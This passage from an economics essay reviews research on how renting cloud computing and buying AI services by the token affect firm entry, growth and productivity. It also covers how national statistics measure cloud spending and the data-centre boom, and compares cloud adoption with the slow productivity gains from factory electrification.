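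The distribution of the gains is more useful for premise 3. Services raised productivity most in industries where sales or output swung widely, and there they helped older factories too. Factories that probably had trouble borrowing gained no more than others. New factories of existing companies also gained when they entered an industry that was new to the parent. So services seem to have helped mainly by letting factories reverse their decisions, rather than by helping those that couldn't afford a computer. The earlier calculation, in which a one-in-four chance of failure made renting the better choice, describes this benefit better than the idea that fixed costs shut new firms out.

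Bought services were the better choice at first, but the gain from them had disappeared by the time a factory was about 11 years old, while the gain from owned computers kept growing until about 18 to 20. Owned computers also made young factories more productive, provided the factories survived.

The main weakness of the study is that the Census question covers all purchased computer services, including training and older kinds of outsourcing. The gains for young factories appeared only after 2009, when cloud services suited to ordinary firms became common. This timing suggests that the cloud caused the gains but does not prove it. About 70 per cent of the factories belonged to companies with several sites, so many of the young ones were not start-ups. The records cover only factories that opened, so they cannot show how many more would have opened if computing had been cheaper.

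### Firms near a telephone exchange

Britain's broadband network provided a cleaner test. Heavy cloud use requires good uploads as well as downloads, and older broadband was poor at uploading. Fibre reached British telephone exchanges at different dates between 2009 and 2014, and its speed fell with distance from the exchange, so firms more than about a kilometre away gained little. The exchanges had been built long before, so a firm's distance from one has little to do with how well it is managed.

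DeStefano, Kneller and Timmis, in *Cloud Computing and Firm Growth*, used this accident of location to study 8,251 British firms in 2008, 2013 and 2015. Fibre at the local exchange raised the chance that a firm used the cloud by about 10 percentage points, and each kilometre from the exchange lowered it by about 3 points. They then used instrumental variables, estimating the cloud's effect from only the part of cloud use that fibre and distance predicted.

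Among firms aged ten or younger in 2008, using the cloud raised employment by 14.3 per cent a year. Over seven years that makes a firm about 2.6 times as large as it would otherwise have been, though the estimate ranges from about 1.4 to 4.7 times. A simple comparison of users with non-users gives only 1.4 times. DeStefano and colleagues think that the firms that adopted the cloud because of fibre were those with most to gain. The average young firm had fewer than 20 employees, so even a large percentage increase added few jobs per firm. Older firms showed no clear growth in staff or sales, and they closed sites and opened fewer new ones.

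Fibre could have helped firms in other ways, such as making online selling easier. DeStefano and colleagues found little sign that fibre predicted online sales or the use of other business software. After an upgrade, young firms close to the exchange grew most, as one would expect if speed mattered.

Sales per worker rose at both young and old firms, but this measure overstates the cloud's benefits. If a firm with 20 workers and $4 million of sales replaces a technician who costs $80,000 with a cloud bill of $80,000, its sales per worker rise by about 5 per cent, from $200,000 to about $210,500. The firm is no more efficient than before. DeStefano and colleagues lacked the data to account fully for capital, so they could not measure productivity as broadly as Jin and McElheran did.

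Older firms that adopted the cloud invested 48 per cent less per worker in their own computing equipment, while young ones showed no clear drop. The shift from buying to renting is therefore clearest in firms that did not grow. Young firms may have avoided purchases they would have needed later, but the figures do not measure this.

The study's largest gap for premise 3 is that it leaves out every firm founded after 2008. It shows that the cloud helped existing young firms grow, but not that it led to new ones. Its estimate that the cloud added about 4 percentage points to British jobs over the seven years also does not subtract the jobs that growing firms took from rivals.

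*Cloud technologies, firm growth and industry concentration* (2024) reports that French firms that bought cloud services also grew faster in the long run, and that small firms gained more than large ones. Take-up by small firms varies, however. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford University, reports research in which small, young American firms adopted the cloud, although larger, older firms usually adopt other technologies first. In the British sample the pattern was the reverse. On average across 2013 and 2015, about 25 per cent of young firms and 35 per cent of older ones used the cloud.

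### More entry, more exit

*The Impact of Cloud Computing and AI on Industry Dynamics and Concentration* (Lu, Phillips and Yang, 2025) does examine firm entry, and compares the effects of the cloud and AI in China. In 2013, China let foreign cloud companies operate through local partners, and a price war began. The price of computing fell sharply and stayed low. The study uses registration records for all Chinese firms from 2007 to 2018 to compare industries by how many of their firms described their business in words linked to the cloud or to AI. The table shows how industries with more cloud-linked or AI-linked firms changed after 2013.

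| Outcome | Industries using more cloud | Industries using more AI |
|---|---|---|
| New firms | More | No change |
| Small firms closing | More | More |
| Large firms closing | More, but by less | Fewer |
| Firms bought by others | More | Fewer |
| Share of sales held by the largest firms | Lower | Higher |
| Firms raising money by selling shares | More, mainly medium and large firms | More, only large firms |

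Lu and colleagues attribute the contrast to costs. Cloud services cut the fixed cost of starting up, so more firms enter, and older firms with their own machines face harder competition. AI needed data, specialists and a great deal of computing, and large firms could spread the cost of these over more sales. When computing became cheaper, those firms were best placed to use it.

The cloud results support the second half of premise 3 more directly than any of the others, because more firms started. But small firms also closed at a higher rate, so the result resembles the pattern of long shots that Ewens and colleagues found in American venture capital.

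The study relies on a single event that made two technologies cheaper, so it cannot show what would have happened if only one had become cheaper. The Chinese government also began promoting both technologies that year and encouraged small firms in particular to use the cloud. Some of the change may be due to that policy, or to the general growth of online business in the industries that Lu and colleagues count as cloud users.

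### From rented servers to bought answers

The firms in the Chinese study mostly built their own AI. Lu and colleagues also draw on Babina, Fedyk, He and Hodson, who found that AI helped large firms most. They measured AI by the specialists a firm employed, so their findings also describe firms that built their own. A firm that buys tokens needs no training data or machines, so its costs look more like a cloud customer's than those of the firms in the Chinese study.

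On that reasoning, the cloud results should carry over to AI services, perhaps more strongly. The factories gained most from bought services when their future was uncertain, and AI models that go out of date within months make planning especially hard. A firm that pays by the token can change models without writing off a machine.

A low starting cost helps a company reach its first customers but does not make it profitable. A web company can usually serve one more customer for almost nothing, but a company selling AI answers pays for each answer. Suppose it has 1,000 customers who each ask 20 questions a day, at the 5.2 cents an answer worked out earlier. Its token bill is $31,200 a month. If each customer pays $20 a month, it takes in $20,000 and loses more with every customer it adds. It could use a cheaper model, limit the number of questions or charge by use itself.

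Access to the model doesn't set the firm apart either, because a rival can buy the same answers the same day. But the rival may lack the firm's customers, records and knowledge of the trade, and older, larger firms tend to have more of all three. Cheap tokens could therefore bring in many new firms while the gains still go to large ones, which would combine both columns of the table.

Few studies can yet settle this for AI bought by use. The Azure records that Demirer and colleagues used show which models firms bought, but not whether the firms grew. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, US Federal Reserve staff (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) found that AI use was growing fast but that most firms still used it lightly or not at all. In a theoretical model of firms of different sizes by Firooz, Leduc and Liu (2026), AI raises productivity but also the margins that firms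 charge above cost, and a subsidy of about 3 per cent of adopters' revenue does the most good. The model is an early draft, and it shows how the two effects could trade off, not which firms are gaining now.

### What the statistics miss

If renting computing does make firms more productive, the gain may be slow to appear in official figures. When a factory buys a $1,000 server, the national accounts record $1,000 of investment, which counts towards gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces. When the factory rents a server, the rent is a running cost, like electricity, and the cloud company makes the investment. If the cloud company pools its machines and needs fewer, investment falls even though customers get as much computing as before. Someone looking only at investment might conclude that firms were using less computing.

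National accounts may also miss some of the investment made by the biggest cloud companies, which build many of their own servers from parts (Byrne, Corrado and Sichel, *The Rise of Cloud Computing*, 2018). A company that assembles a $1,000 server from $600 of parts has invested $1,000, but the accounts record no investment if they treat the parts as supplies used up that year, like stationery. This may help to explain why American investment in computing equipment looked weak in years when the cloud was growing fast.

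Changing prices also make it hard to measure how much computing firms buy. Byrne, Corrado and Sichel estimated that, allowing for quality, the price of Amazon's computing fell by about 7 per cent a year from 2009 to 2016, and that of its storage by about 17 per cent. If a firm's computing bill rises by 10 per cent while the price falls by 7 per cent, the firm is getting about 18 per cent more computing, but statisticians who assumed a steady price would record an increase of only 10 per cent.

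The problem is worse for tokens because their quality changes quickly. OpenRouter's customers paid about the same average price per input token throughout 2025 while moving to much better models. A price index based on that average would show no gain to buyers, even though an index that held quality constant would show a very large one, perhaps larger than buyers noticed. Firms that sell better services at the same price will look no more productive if the price indexes for those services don't account for the improvement.

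### What the building boom has added

Spending on data centres is much easier to see in national accounts than the benefits of using them. The Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software made up 4 per cent of American GDP in the first half of 2025 but 92 per cent of its growth, according to Fortune (2025). A small part of GDP can account for most of its growth because growth is itself small relative to GDP. For example, if an economy grows from $1,000 to $1,010 and this investment rises from $31 to $40, the investment accounts for $9 of the $10 increase.

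Growth would not necessarily have been close to zero without the boom. Furman pointed out that interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower, and that other industries would have grown more. The calculation also leaves out imports. If a data-centre project costs $100 and $70 of that goes on imported equipment, it adds $100 to investment but only $30 to American output.

*The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate what the American economy would look like without the AI boom. It estimated that building data centres had raised GDP by only about 0.3 per cent, or about $90 billion a year in an economy of roughly $30 trillion, mainly because most of the equipment was imported. The accompanying rise in share prices had a larger effect, because people spend more when they feel richer. Together the two had raised GDP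 by about 0.6 per cent and cut unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points.

The effect would have been larger in a weak economy, but employment was already about as high as the Fed thinks it can go, and inflation was above its target. Extra demand therefore pushes up interest rates, which holds back other investment, such as housing. Carollo and colleagues found that the prices of things data centres need, such as memory chips, had also risen, so other buyers of those chips pay more too.

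In *What If?*, Furman calls this the result of one model, not the definitive truth. The Fed's model tends to show small responses, partly because it captures offsetting forces, but its assumptions also come from calmer times and may understate large shocks. The model works about equally well in reverse, so if the building stopped and the share-price gains vanished, the economy would lose roughly what it had gained.

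These estimates measure the building of data centres and would be much the same if every firm owned its own chips. They leave out any productivity gains from using AI. Furman thinks such gains have begun but calls the signs "debatable and not large". Carollo and colleagues also found only small effects so far, and attribute the recent pickup in American productivity to causes that predate the spread of generative AI.

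### The comparison with electricity

People who expect larger gains later often point to electricity. A nineteenth-century factory that made its own power needed a steam engine big enough for its busiest hour, plus boilers, coal and someone to tend them. A central power station could serve factories by day, trams at rush hour and lamps in the evening, so it used its generators more fully and sold power for less. A workshop that could not afford a steam engine could buy a small motor. Lu and colleagues cite research finding that electrification, like the cloud, led more firms to enter and more to exit.

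*Cloud Computing and Electricity* (Brynjolfsson, Hofmann and Jordan, 2010) describes several differences between computing and electricity that affect whether computing can be sold like a utility. Electricity has hardly changed in a century, but computing changes every year, so buyers have to keep choosing what to buy. Many programs are also harder to scale than a power supply. If a tenth of a job has to run in sequence, a thousand machines finish it less than ten times as fast as one. Distance adds delay, which hardly matters to someone waiting several seconds for a model's answer but matters a great deal to a robot trying to avoid a collision.

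Cloud computing and electricity also differ as businesses. Any lamp works with any power company, but a program written for one cloud may not run on another. Using the cloud, unlike using electricity, also involves handing over data that may be confidential.

Brynjolfsson, Hofmann and Jordan also argued that much of computing's value comes from the changes its users make around it. The history of electricity is a useful guide here. Edison opened a central power station in New York in 1882. The economic historian Paul David noted in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) that electric motors supplied only about 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories around 1900, and about half around 1920. The great rise in factory productivity came in the 1920s.

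The delay had to do with how factories were built. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned a long overhead shaft, and belts carried the motion to each machine. If the shaft took 30 horsepower to turn and each of 20 machines took 2, the factory needed 70 horsepower with all the machines running and 38 with only four running, although those four used just 8. Many owners at first replaced the engine with one large electric motor and kept the shaft, so they kept most of the waste.

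The bigger savings came when each machine had its own motor. A factory could then run only the machines it needed. It could also arrange them on one floor in the order of the work, instead of packing them around a shaft, often on several floors. This layout usually required a new building, so owners whose old buildings were still sound had good reason to wait.

Economists call this kind of adaptation co-invention. Technology Policy Institute's *Cloud Computing Co Invention for the Masses* (2020) argues that it may happen faster with the cloud than with earlier computing, because many more firms can take part. Paying by use makes experiments cheap, as the venture capital record shows. But an insurer whose clerks copy claims into a chatbot and retype its answers into the old system hasn't reorganized its work. To gain much more, it would have to decide which claims a person needs to see, retrain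 the clerks and rewrite the system, and the price of the tokens covers none of that work.
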